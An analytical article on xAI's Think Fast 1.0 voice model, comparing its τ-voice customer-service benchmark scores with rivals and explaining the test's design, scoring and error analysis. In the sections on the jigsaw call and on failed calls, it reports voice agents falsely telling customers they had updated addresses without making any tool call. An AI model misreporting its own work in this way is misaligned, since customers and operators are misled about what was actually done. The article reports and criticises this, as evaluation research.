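OpenAI released GPT Realtime 2 on 7 May 2026, two weeks after Think Fast 1.0, and openly let developers choose between more reasoning and less delay. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes five levels of reasoning, from "minimal" to "xhigh". A restaurant's booking line can use a low level and a bank's fraud line a high one. The default is "low", so callers got the 2.33-second delay that Artificial Analysis measured at "high" only if a developer chose that level. xAI offers only "high" and "none", which makes sense if reasoning really adds no delay for callers.

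More reasoning can also raise the price. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, an hour of input audio costs $3.07 with GPT Realtime 2 at the lowest reasoning level and $4.14 at "high". xAI charged for Think Fast 1.0 by the minute, however many reasoning tokens it used.

OpenAI covers the remaining delay with speech. Developers can turn on preambles, which are short phrases such as "let me check that" before the main response, and the model can announce its tool calls with phrases like "checking your calendar". In its prompting guide of August 2026, xAI also advises developers to "use preambles to mask latency" and suggests a short line such as "I'm checking that now" before every tool call. This advice doesn't contradict xAI's claim, because a preamble covers the time the business's own software needs as well as the model's reasoning. But a quick reply from either company's model may be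 only a preamble.

*Introducing GPT‑Live* describes a later OpenAI voice model that hands web searches and harder reasoning to a separate, more powerful model, then brings the result back into the conversation. xAI's guide also has a template for pairing its voice model with a stronger text model that does the reasoning. This gives callers the benefit of a large model without making it produce the speech, but the voice model still has to say something until the result arrives.

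### The months spelled with an X

xAI's launch announcement has one example of what the reasoning is for. Under the heading "Harder to fool", xAI shows the question "Which months of the year are spelled with the letter X?" Think Fast 1.0 correctly answers that none are. An answer labelled "Other Models" names February.

The question is a reasonable trap because it implies that at least one such month exists, and a model trying to be helpful may name one. Language models also process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter, so they don't have direct access to a word's spelling. Reasoning should help with both problems, because the model can spell out the twelve months and check each one.

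The example is very weak evidence. xAI chose the question and doesn't name the competing model or say how many models it asked, how often, or with what settings. A model that gets this question wrong once may get it right the next time. xAI also doesn't show what Think Fast 1.0 answers with its reasoning off, so it might have answered correctly without reasoning.

The example doesn't show reasoning during speech either. The reply begins with "None", so the model had chosen its answer before it spoke. xAI also writes there that the model reasons through such cases "before responding", which is hard to reconcile with reasoning only while it speaks. The model may have checked the months while the caller was still talking, or in the second or so before its first word. If it checked them after the caller stopped, that probably added some delay.

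A useful test would ask several named models hundreds of trick questions, each more than once, with reasoning on and off. Big Bench Audio comes closer to this than xAI's example does. Think Fast 1.0 got 97.1% of the benchmark's questions right, but that score doesn't show how many it would have got right without reasoning.

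## What does the τ-voice test measure?

τ-voice tests whether a model can do what a support agent must: find the caller's account, follow the company's rules and change the right record. A model can answer the questions in Big Bench Audio, by contrast, without looking anything up. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) described the test in March 2026, five weeks before xAI launched Think Fast 1.0. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in May, according to co-author Barres.

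Three of the four authors worked at Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, and the fourth, Karthik Narasimhan, at Princeton University. Sierra makes none of the models in the paper, but it benefits if businesses conclude that a voice model alone isn't reliable enough to answer their phones. Sierra has published the code, and its public leaderboard includes records of the calls behind each voice score, so outsiders can check the results.

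### Tasks from a text test

The 278 tasks come from τ²-bench, a 2025 test in which AI agents deal with simulated customers by text.

| Business | Tasks | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | Returns, exchanges, cancellations and changes to orders, often several in one call |
| Airline | 50 | Flight changes, cancellations and seat upgrades |
| Telecom | 114 | Plan changes, billing questions and service activation |

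In each task the caller has a script, and the agent has a database, a set of tools and a written policy. The retail policy, for example, lets the agent cancel an order only if it is still pending and the customer either no longer needs it or ordered it by mistake. Before making any change, the agent has to list the details and get a clear yes from the customer.

According to Sierra's blog post *τ-voice*, the test uses the same tasks, tools, policies and scoring software as the text version. A text model can therefore attempt the same problems as a voice agent.

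The voice test also inherited the text test's mistakes. A Princeton University page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, counts 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as faulty, for example because the answer key is wrong or the policy contradicts itself. On 18 March 2026, Sierra released a larger set of tests that includes τ-voice, and its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, describes corrections to the tasks for all three businesses. The τ-voice paper is dated the day before and does not mention the corrections, so its results may come from either the original or the corrected tasks.

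### How a simulated call works

Both sides of each call are automated. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI text model, generates the caller's lines, and speech synthesis from the company ElevenLabs turns them into audio. The test software adds phone compression and, on some calls, noise, then sends the audio to the voice agent through its maker's ordinary API.

The software divides the call into steps of 200 milliseconds. In every step the caller and the agent each send exactly 200 milliseconds of audio, which may be silence, so both can talk at the same time. If an agent delivers a second of speech in one step, the software plays the first 200 milliseconds and stores the other 800. If an interruption cuts the agent off two steps later, the software has played 600 milliseconds and discards the remaining 400.

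The call's clock counts these steps rather than real seconds, so no time passes in the call while GPT-4.1 decides what the caller says next, even if that takes a second or more. This works because the voice services of OpenAI, Google and xAI keep time by the amount of audio they receive. The testers can therefore use a capable but slow model as the caller. To check that the waits didn't disturb the agents, Ray and colleagues added artificial delays of five seconds and saw no ill effects.

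The caller normally waits for one second of silence before replying. If the agent talks over the caller, the caller stops talking after a second. If the agent goes silent, the caller asks whether it is still there, and hangs up after two unanswered attempts.

Each agent takes the test under two sets of conditions.

| | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Two, both American | Five, most with foreign accents |
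| Phone compression | Yes | Yes |
| Background noise | None | A busy street, a television or people talking |
| Sudden noises, such as a car horn | None | About one a minute |
| Lost audio | None | About 2% |
| Muffled speech | None | One utterance in five |
| Coughs, sneezes and remarks to other people | None | About two every three minutes |
| Interruptions and backchannels | None | A language model decides every two seconds |

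The background noise is mild. It averages 15 decibels below the caller's voice, so the voice has about 32 times as much power. Sudden noises, such as car horns, range from 10 decibels below the voice to 5 above it. The loudest have about three times the power of the speech they cover.

Every agent gets the same instruction to ask callers to spell out names, email addresses and ID numbers, and to ask again if it can't find the account.

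### How the test scores a call

An agent passes a task only if the final database matches the correct one and the caller received any information the task required. Software compares the databases, and a language model judges the spoken information because an agent can phrase the same fact in many ways. The main score, pass@1, is the share of tasks that the agent passes on a single attempt.

Few voice tests check results this strictly. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 evaluations of spoken conversation and found that only 13 check the state of an outside system or a record of the agent's actions. The others rely on weaker evidence, such as a judgement of the conversation.

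However, a correct database doesn't guarantee a good call. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which describes a test of voice agents in banking, notes that checking only the database misses the order of the agent's actions. It also misses private information given to the wrong person, since that leaves the database unchanged. On τ-voice, an agent that skipped a required confirmation but made the right change would probably still pass.

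Ray and colleagues measure the quality of the conversation separately, and these four measures don't affect pass@1.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | The average of two shares: caller turns that get a reply, and caller interruptions after which the agent stops within two seconds |
| Latency | The average of two times: how long the agent takes to reply, and how long it takes to stop when interrupted |
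| Interruption rate | How often the agent starts speaking before the caller has finished, as a share of the caller's turns (above 100% if it does so several times per turn) |
| Selectivity | The average share of backchannels, coughs or sneezes, and remarks to other people that the agent correctly ignores |

### A call about a jigsaw puzzle

Ray and colleagues publish one failed retail call in full. The agent was a live audio version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The caller, "Mei Patel", wanted to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for the easiest one available and to correct her address on her account and all her orders. She called from a busy street and spoke with a Sichuan accent. Under her script, she couldn't remember her email address.

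| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:05 | Patel explains both problems. The agent talks over her twice, first to say hello and then to offer help. |
| 0:22 | The agent searches for pat.doe@example.com, an address she never gave, and finds nothing. |
| 0:41 | She starts to spell her name. The agent interrupts halfway, but finds her account once she has given the rest and her zip code. |
| 1:07 | The agent asks which problem to deal with first. She interrupts with "Jigsaw first" and gets five seconds of silence. |
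| 1:22 | She asks someone else to give her a moment. The agent stops and tells her to take her time. |
| 2:01 | She says "mm-hmm", and the agent correctly carries on. |
| 2:08 | She accepts a 500-piece puzzle. The agent goes silent again and never makes the exchange. |
| 2:25 | She corrects the house number from 443 to 445, and the agent updates her account. |
| 2:50 | She agrees to have the address on one order changed too. The agent claims to have done it, but makes no tool call. |
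| 2:59 | She thanks the agent and ends the call. |

To pass, the agent had to change four things: the address on Patel's account, the address on each of two orders, and the puzzle. It changed one and scored zero, the same score an agent would get for doing nothing. Patel ended the call politely, so anyone judging by her last words would have thought it went well.

The task also contains a trap that this agent never reached. Under the shop's policy, nobody can modify an order once its items have changed. The jigsaw was in one of the two orders with the wrong address, so an agent that took "Jigsaw first" literally would have lost the chance to correct that address. An agent that heard every word correctly would still have to read the policy carefully and plan ahead.

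### The results in March 2026

The xAI model in the paper is from the company's December 2025 service, the predecessor of Think Fast 1.0. In cells with two scores, the first is for clean calls and the second is for realistic ones.

| Agent | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 81% | 83% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76% | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| xAI, December 2025 service | 48% / 39% | 46% / 36% | 58% / 40% | 51% / 38% |
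| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 71% / 45% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 21% | 49% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, live audio version | 45% / 30% | 28% / 30% | 20% / 18% | 31% / 26% |

xAI came first overall, but only because of telecom. Its lead over OpenAI of two or three points is also too small to mean much. By a rough calculation, each overall score has a margin of error of about six points either way. When Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks a second time, OpenAI's average on clean calls fell from 71% to 67.5%, which means that it scored only about 64% on the second run.

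The overall scores fit a simple average of the scores for the three businesses. For xAI's clean calls, (48 + 46 + 58) ÷ 3 ≈ 51. Each airline task therefore counts more than twice as much as a retail or telecom task, so any remaining faults in the airline tasks affect the overall score more.

The plain-language summary on ICML's page for *τ-Voice* attributes the gap between text and voice largely to voice itself. The comparison doesn't support that, because GPT-5 is a different model and can reason for as long as it needs before replying. In text, GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason, scored 31 points below GPT-5 and only three points above what xAI's voice model scored on clean calls. Much of the gap may therefore come from a lack of reasoning. Sierra credits reasoning for xAI's later rise from 38% to 67% with Think Fast 1.0.

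A cascaded system built on GPT-5 would make a fairer comparison, and Ray and colleagues list tests of cascaded systems as future work. The drop in score from clean to realistic calls is better evidence of how noise, accents and interruptions affect performance, since the model stays the same. The drop was 12 to 14 points for xAI and OpenAI, and five for Google.

The conversation measures, taken on realistic calls, show a different weakness in each agent.

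| Agent | Latency | Responsiveness | Interruption rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| Google | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |

OpenAI's model stopped every time the caller interrupted, but it also stopped for almost every "mm-hmm". xAI's model correctly ignored 93% of such backchannels but only 21% of remarks to other people, a difference that its selectivity score of 57% does not show.

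xAI's model interrupted 84% of the caller's turns, compared with 44% on clean calls. Lin and colleagues found that the same model usually stayed silent while a person kept talking, so the rate may depend heavily on the kind of call. xAI's model still got the highest overall score, but a simulated caller tolerates interruptions that many people would not.

### The effect of accents

To find out what made realistic calls harder, Ray and colleagues took the clean retail calls and added one difficulty at a time.

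| Retail calls | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48% | 71% | 45% |
| Noise only | 46% | 67% | 40% |
| Accents only | 30% | 60% | 44% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking only | 52% | 57% | 33% |
| All three | 39% | 45% | 30% |

Accents alone reduced the number of tasks xAI's model passed from 55 to 34 out of 114. Google's model passed almost as many tasks with the same accents as without them, so the voices must have been intelligible. This was a strong reason for businesses whose callers have many different accents to be wary of xAI's model.

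The size of the effect is uncertain, though. With noise and interruptions added to the accents, xAI's model passed 44 tasks, ten more than with accents alone. Chance explains at least part of that difference. Ray and colleagues write that the other difficulties partly compensate, but they don't explain how noise could help a model understand an accent.

The five voices also differ from the two American ones in more than accent. In the descriptions given to the speech synthesiser, a caller from Dhaka speaks slowly and distractedly, as if from far away, a Senegalese caller is hurried and annoyed, and another caller is a woman in her eighties with no stated accent. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which describes another test of voice agents, acknowledges the same problem with its French-accented voice, since changing the accent also changes the voice. Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative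 rather than definitive. They tested only xAI's earlier model this way, so the results don't show whether Think Fast 1.0 has the same weakness.

### Why the calls failed

Two people reviewed 91 failed calls and identified the first serious error in each. They agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion. The calls came from two groups of tasks. In the first, two text models had succeeded but most voice agents failed even on clean calls. In the second, most voice agents succeeded on clean calls but failed on realistic ones.

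| First serious error | Failed on clean calls | Failed only on realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned badly or ignored instructions | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard the caller | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent didn't hear the caller or went silent | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller made the error | 9 | 5 |
| **Total** | **43** | **48** |

The agent was responsible for 79% of the failures in the first group and 90% in the second. Ray and colleagues conclude that the test mostly measures the agents rather than flaws in the simulation. That seems right, but the caller caused 14 of the 91 failures, through faulty reasoning or by hanging up too early.

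Authentication, the step in which the agent finds the account and checks who is calling, was the main obstacle in both groups. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and one wrong letter is enough to fail the whole task. On realistic calls, some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts.

The problem persisted in newer models. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) reports that later OpenAI and Google models found the account using exactly the right details in only 81–85% of English calls. Ray and Barres have since built a separate test, *τ-Elicitation* (2026), to measure how well voice agents capture names and other exact details.

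Agents also claimed to have done things that they hadn't. In one call, the agent made no tool call but told the customer that it had updated the shipping address, as Gemini did with Patel's order. After a false confirmation, the customer doesn't know to try again and may discover the mistake only when the parcel goes to the wrong house. The pass@1 score counts this the same as a failure that the agent admits.

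According to the authors' ICML summary, most failures are basic lapses, such as forgetting part of a request, rather than deep reasoning failures. In the paper, "logical" errors are the largest category in the first group. The two accounts are compatible because the "logical" category is broad and includes simple slips, such as not asking a caller to spell a name.

### How well the test represents real callers

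Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller is more patient than a real one and has a perfect memory. Research on the original text τ-bench suggests that such differences affect results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative, gave complete information sooner and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

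The bias may not always favour the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on hard ones. The simulated customers worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

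The instructions for τ-voice's simulated caller address some of this by having it start vaguely, give one detail at a time and sometimes forget things. Nobody appears to have repeated the voice test with human callers, which Ray and colleagues list as future work. For *τ-Multilingual*, reviewers blamed the simulated caller for only 5 of 104 failed calls, but that test used a much newer model as the caller, so the result can't be applied to the March test.

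The caller also reads a transcript of the agent's words instead of hearing them, so the test doesn't penalize an agent for mispronouncing a confirmation code. Nor can the caller mishear a code that the agent reads back. Ray and colleagues reply that their reviewers could understand the agent's speech in all 91 failed calls. But intelligible speech can still contain mistakes. In *τ-Multilingual*, 6% to 20% of utterances had a significant audible error, depending on the system, and some of these errors were wrong numbers or dates.

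Tools in τ-voice return results instantly, so the test omits the silences that slow lookups cause on real calls. Ray and colleagues plan to add tool delays.

The March test covers only English and uses only synthetic voices. Synthetic speech is common in tests of this kind. Of the 21 that Negi and colleagues classed as measuring the outcome of a task, only five used human speech. When a test uses recorded speech, as Lin and colleagues' does, the agent can't get answers to its questions.

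τ-voice does not measure how natural the agent sounds or how satisfied a caller would be. Zhou and colleagues found that the text test's pass-or-fail score had little relation to how people rated their conversations. A business can learn from a τ-voice score how often an agent gets simulated tasks right, but it would have to find out from its own callers whether they are willing to use the agent again.

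## Why does the model have two scores on the same test?

xAI reported at launch that Think Fast 1.0 passed 67.3% of the τ-voice tasks. Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% in its own results, published on 23 June 2026. Both scores put the model in first place, but the difference would matter to a business, because the model fails about one simulated call in three by xAI's figure and nearly one in two by Artificial Analysis's.

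### The launch figures

xAI presented its results as bar charts, one for each of the three businesses in the test. The Daily Pac gives the numbers, but it attaches some of them to the wrong models. It credits Grok Voice Fast 1.0, xAI's previous model, with 45.6% in retail, 64% in airline and 40.4% in telecom. Those average 50%, yet the same article gives the model's overall score as 38.3%.

Only one way of assigning the scores to the models produces the published totals:

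| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Fast 1.0 | 62.3% | 66% | 73.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 45.6% | 64% | 21.9% | 43.8% |
| Grok Voice Fast 1.0 | 38.6% | 36% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 44.7% | 40% | 21.1% | 35.3% |

The mix-up probably happened because xAI's announcement lists the models in the same order for every business, while the article lists the scores from highest to lowest. The two orders match in telecom.

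The correction changes how Think Fast 1.0 compares with its competitors. On airline calls, it completed 33 of 50 tasks and Gemini completed 32, a two-point lead that gave an airline almost no basis for choosing between them. In telecom it led Gemini by 52 points, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of its overall lead.

Two of the three comparison scores seem to come from the paper in which Ray and colleagues introduced the test. On realistic calls, the paper reports scores of 39%, 36% and 40% for xAI's December 2025 service, which average 38.3%, and 45%, 40% and 21% for GPT Realtime 1.5, which average 35.3%. So xAI did not choose the conditions under which its main American competitor's model was tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is newer than the models in the paper, so its score must come from a later test.

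The 67.3% that xAI advertises also appears, rounded to 67%, in a Sierra blog post, which Barres dates to 1 May 2026. In it, Ray and colleagues plot the score on the test's official progress chart. According to Sierra's *𝜏-Bench leaderboard*, outside parties can submit results, and Sierra marks an entry as verified if it includes full recordings of the calls. Checking recordings can confirm that the agent passed those calls, but not that it would do as well on a second attempt.

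xAI doesn't say in its announcement who ran the calls, and neither does Sierra in its post. Sierra keeps the official callers' voices private, so if the entry used those voices, Sierra either ran the calls itself or gave xAI access to them. Ray and colleagues write only that they have worked with "every major audio-native provider", meaning the main makers of speech-to-speech models.

### Which models scored lower the second time

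Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* includes all four models from xAI's charts. It also includes OpenAI's GPT Realtime of August 2025, which Sierra had tested as well.

| Model | Launch or Sierra score | Score from Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Fast 1.0 | 67.3% | 52.1% | −15.2 |
| Grok Voice Fast 1.0 | 38.3% | 27.4% | −10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 43.8% | 37.7% (high reasoning) | −6.1 |
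| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 35.3% | 38.8% | +3.5 |
| GPT Realtime, August 2025 | 30% | 30.4% | about 0 |

The same model came first in both xAI's charts and the later results, but the order of the other three changed. GPT Realtime 1.5 rose from fourth to second, and xAI's previous model went from three points ahead of GPT Realtime 1.5 to 11 points behind it.

### Could the gap be chance?

The model and the simulated caller behave somewhat differently on each run, so any score contains some random error, whose typical size is called the standard error. For a score near 52% on 278 tasks, each run once, this is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 278) ≈ 0.03, or three percentage points. The launch score's standard error is about the same.

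The difference between the two scores has a combined error of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points. The 15.2-point gap is more than three times that. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The true odds are probably lower still, because Artificial Analysis averages each model's three newest runs where it has them. Its leaderboard lists the models with fewer than three runs, and Think Fast 1.0 isn't among them. The launch score looks like a single run, since 71 of 114 retail tasks, 33 of 50 airline tasks and 84 of 114 telecom tasks give exactly the published percentages.

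A company could also run the test many times and submit its best result. There is no evidence that xAI did this, and it wouldn't explain the gap. With a standard error of three points, the best of ten runs would average about five points above the model's usual score.

One score in each pair comes from three runs and the other from a single run, so the standard error of each difference in the table is about 3.5 points. The change for GPT Realtime 1.5 could easily be chance, and Gemini's six-point drop could be too. The 11-point drop for xAI's previous model is much harder to attribute to chance. So only xAI's two models clearly scored lower in Artificial Analysis's runs.

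The drop in the older model's score makes it less likely that xAI inflated the launch score. Ray and colleagues measured the older model themselves and published the result in March, before Think Fast 1.0 existed, and its score still fell by 11 points. If the same cause lowered Think Fast 1.0's score by 11 points, chance could explain the remaining drop of about four points.

### How the two tests differed

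The two versions of the test have a great deal in common, according to Ray and colleagues and the methodology page from Artificial Analysis.

| | Sierra | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 114 retail, 50 airline, 114 telecom | Same numbers |
| Model that writes the caller's lines | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 |
| Speech synthesis | ElevenLabs v3 | ElevenLabs v3 |
| How the caller follows the agent | Reads the agent's transcript | Reads the agent's transcript |
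| Callers' voices | Official set, kept private | New set, made from adapted versions of Sierra's public descriptions |
| Runs of Think Fast 1.0 | Apparently one | Apparently three |

Differences in audio conditions probably don't explain the gap. xAI's comparison scores match the paper's scores for realistic calls, and xAI says its own result also came from realistic conditions. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark*, a second-hand summary, says that Artificial Analysis also added accents, background noise and lost audio. If Artificial Analysis had used clean calls for some of the tasks, its scores should have been higher, not lower.

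The method of averaging doesn't explain the gap either. The launch score is an average across the three businesses, as are the paper's overall scores. Counting every task equally gives almost the same result, 188 out of 278, or 67.6%. The change would matter more for Gemini, whose launch score would fall from 43.8% to 39.2% because its best results came from the small airline set. But Artificial Analysis probably averages by business too, because no whole number of passes out of 278 tasks, or out of 834 in three runs, rounds to its score of 52.1%.

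#### Reasoning settings

A model's reasoning setting can change its τ-voice score by about 10 percentage points. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scores 37.7% with high reasoning and 26.2% with minimal reasoning. GPT Realtime 2 scores 39.8% with high reasoning and 30.8% with minimal reasoning, though the 30.8% comes from a single run.

If Artificial Analysis tested Think Fast 1.0 with its reasoning off, that could explain most of the 15-point gap. Neither tester states the setting, but reasoning is on by default, so Artificial Analysis would have had to turn it off. This explanation also fails for xAI's previous model. Ray and colleagues attribute the jump between the two models to the newer one's reasoning, which implies that the older one had none.

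The same uncertainty affects Gemini. xAI's charts don't give its reasoning level, so the six-point drop assumes that the launch test also used high reasoning. If it used minimal reasoning, the fair comparison is with 26.2%, and Gemini's drop would be nearly 18 points. The problem would then not be specific to xAI's models.

#### Corrected tasks

The task corrections that Sierra released in March 2026 also tightened the scoring. Whoever tested Think Fast 1.0 in April probably used the corrected tasks, while the scores for GPT Realtime 1.5 and xAI's previous model may come from the uncorrected ones. If so, part of Think Fast 1.0's lead at launch could be due to the corrections.

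That would make the launch comparison less fair, but it doesn't explain why Artificial Analysis got a lower score. Artificial Analysis published its results three months after the corrections, so it may have used them too, but it doesn't state which version it ran.

#### Instructions to the agent

The paper's standard instructions tell agents to have callers spell out names and email addresses. Artificial Analysis says only that it prompts the model as a customer support agent and gives it tools and a policy document. Without the spelling instruction, an agent would probably find fewer accounts and so pass fewer tasks. The instruction may help some models more than others, but nobody has published a test of this.

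It is also unclear whether Think Fast 1.0 had the standard instructions in April. Sierra's leaderboard accepts custom submissions, and a company could write instructions that suit its own model better. Custom instructions might explain some of Think Fast 1.0's gap, but not the older model's, because Ray and colleagues gave that model the same instructions as its competitors.

#### The callers' voices

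The voices are the clearest documented difference between the two tests. Ray and colleagues found that accents alone lowered the score of xAI's previous model on retail calls by 18 points. Both testers use the same cast of callers but had the voices made separately, and the same written description, such as "a thick Sichuan Mandarin accent", can produce voices that differ a lot in how easy they are to understand. If the voices Artificial Analysis used were harder for xAI's models to understand, that would explain why both models lost points.

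Sierra assumed when it built the test that this wouldn't matter much. It gives developers a script for generating voices that Ray and colleagues call equivalent, and they expect improvements made with those voices to carry over to the official test. A change to a model can raise its score with both sets of voices even if the two scores differ.

OpenAI's results count against this explanation. Accents lowered GPT Realtime 1.5's score by 11 points in the same retail experiment, yet Artificial Analysis gave the model a slightly higher score than Sierra did. For the explanation to hold, the new voices would have to be harder for xAI's models but not for OpenAI's. That is possible, since a model can struggle with one speaker and not another, but only a test with both sets of voices could confirm it.

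#### Turn-taking and connections

Another possible cause is the software that connects each model to the test. Poor turn-detection settings there would make the agent interrupt callers or miss what they say, and could affect both of xAI's models in the same way. Neither tester reports its settings.

A separate Artificial Analysis test of turn-taking, which covers pauses, interruptions and backchannels, gives this idea some indirect support. The three models that lost points on τ-voice scored between 72% and 78% on that test, while the two OpenAI models that lost none scored 94% and 96%. Models that are weak at turn-taking may depend more on the right settings. But five models are very few, and the pattern could equally reflect a difference in how the testers connected to OpenAI's service.

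Lost connections could have a similar effect. For the second version of its test, Artificial Analysis reruns calls lost to technical errors and calls in which the simulated caller contradicts its own instructions. Its description of the first version, which produced the 52.1%, mentions neither rule. If the first version counted dropped calls as failures, a less reliable service would score lower even if the model was just as capable. xAI may also have changed its service between April and June without changing the model's name.

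None of these explanations fits every model in the table. The voices and the connection settings are the most plausible because either could have lowered the scores of both xAI models, including the one that Sierra measured itself.

### Which conclusions hold under both scores

Think Fast 1.0's first place is credible. It led by 23.5 points in the April figures and by 12.3 in June, when its closest competitor was GPT Realtime 2, which OpenAI released after xAI's launch. Both leads are too large to be due to chance, and Artificial Analysis gains nothing from a win for xAI.

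Its success rate is much less certain, and some claims about the model depend on which score is right. Ray and colleagues write that, with Think Fast 1.0, voice agents passed the 54% that GPT-4.1 scores on the same tasks in text. They also calculate that voice agents now achieve about 79% of the best text models' performance (67 ÷ 85). With the score from Artificial Analysis, the model falls short of GPT-4.1 by less than the margin of error and achieves 61% of the best text models' performance.

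Artificial Analysis has since changed the test, so later results won't settle the question. The second version has 50 tasks for each business, a newer model playing the caller, and only two voices. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions can't be compared.

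## How did it compare with its rivals and successors?

Think Fast 1.0 came first on τ-voice at its launch and again when Artificial Analysis ran the test, but τ-voice covers only customer-service calls. Other tests measure how well a voice model reasons, how it handles pauses and interruptions, and whether people like talking to it. Think Fast 1.0 was among the best at reasoning, but OpenAI's models were far better at handling pauses and interruptions. xAI replaced it as the default within four months.

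### Reasoning about spoken questions

Artificial Analysis made Big Bench Audio by having 23 synthetic voices read out 1,000 questions from an existing written test, 250 of each of four types.

| Type | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| Formal fallacies | Whether a conclusion follows from its premises |
| Navigate | Whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start |
| Object counting | How many things of one kind are in a list |
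| Web of lies | Whether someone is truthful, given a chain of people who vouch for or accuse each other |

In one question of the last type, Leda is truthful and Alexis calls her a liar. Sal calls Alexis a liar, Phoebe says Sal is truthful, and Gwenn says Phoebe is truthful. Alexis is lying about Leda, so Sal, Phoebe and Gwenn are all truthful. This is easy to work out on paper, but most people would lose track if they heard it once over the phone.

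Think Fast 1.0 answered 97.1% of questions correctly. In May 2026 it ranked second to Step-Audio R1.1, a Chinese model that scored 97.6%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live both scored 96.6% with high reasoning. The gap between the highest and lowest of these four scores was ten questions out of 1,000, which is too small to rank the models.

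The score is also a poor guide to customer service performance. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, xAI's previous model, Grok Voice Fast 1.0, scored 93.3% on Big Bench Audio. Think Fast 1.0 scored four points higher on that benchmark and 25 points higher on τ-voice, which Artificial Analysis also ran. Most of what made it a better support agent must therefore be something Big Bench Audio doesn't measure.

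By late November, the test barely distinguished the best models from one another. The Chinese edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists Ming-3.0-audio-flash, from the Chinese company Ant Group, at 99.8%.

### Pauses, interruptions and "mm-hmm"

Full Duplex Bench is an academic test of turn-taking. Lin and colleagues used its third version for their study of self-corrections. Artificial Analysis runs parts of two earlier versions, covering four situations.

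| Situation | The model passes if it |
|---|---|
| The user pauses but hasn't finished | Stays silent |
| The user finishes | Replies promptly |
| The user interrupts with a question or a new topic | Responds to what the user just said |
| The user says "yeah" or "mm-hmm" while the model is speaking | Keeps talking |

Think Fast 1.0 scored 77.8%. GPT Realtime 2 scored 95.3% with high reasoning and 96.1% with minimal reasoning, and the older GPT Realtime 1.5 scored 95.7%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored slightly lower than Think Fast, at 74.3% with high reasoning.

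Callers could have very different experiences with models that have the same combined score of 77.8%. If the four situations count equally, a model could get that score by failing about one time in five in each, or by handling three perfectly and failing nearly nine times in ten in the fourth. In the second case, the agent might keep cutting callers off or keep breaking off its own explanations, depending on which situation it handles badly.

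Results for xAI's previous model suggest that interruptions were a weakness. Lin and colleagues found that it interrupted the speaker in 25.5% of cases, compared with 13.5% for GPT Realtime 1.5, and on τ-voice it interrupted callers far more often than its competitors did. The previous model scored 71.6% on Full Duplex Bench, and Think Fast 1.0 improved only modestly on that score.

A model can also do well on Full Duplex Bench without being much use. NVIDIA's PersonaPlex scores 91.0% on it but only 19.1% on Big Bench Audio. Conversely, an agent that keeps interrupting can still pass τ-voice if it makes the right change to the account, which is how Think Fast 1.0 could lead that test despite its weak turn-taking.

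### The combined index of June 2026

On 23 June Artificial Analysis launched a Speech to Speech Index, which averaged scores from Big Bench Audio, Full Duplex Bench and its own runs of τ-voice. Think Fast 1.0 came second.

| Model | Big Bench Audio | Full Duplex Bench | τ-voice | Index | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2, high reasoning | 96.6% | 95.3% | 39.8% | 77.2% | $4.14 |
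| Think Fast 1.0 | 97.1% | 77.8% | 52.1% | 75.7% | $3.00 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 81.4% | 95.7% | 38.8% | 72.0% | $11.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 96.6% | 74.3% | 37.7% | 69.5% | $1.75 |

The cost is what Artificial Analysis paid per hour of question audio for answers to 40 Big Bench Audio questions. An hour of real conversation may cost more or less than this with companies that don't charge by the minute.

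Think Fast 1.0 scored 12.3 points higher than GPT Realtime 2 on τ-voice but 17.5 points lower on Full Duplex Bench, so the order of the top two depended on how the benchmarks were weighted. Think Fast 1.0 would have come first with 40% of the weight on τ-voice and 27% on Full Duplex Bench. A business that mainly wanted correct changes to customer accounts could reasonably have preferred it, especially as it cost 28% less.

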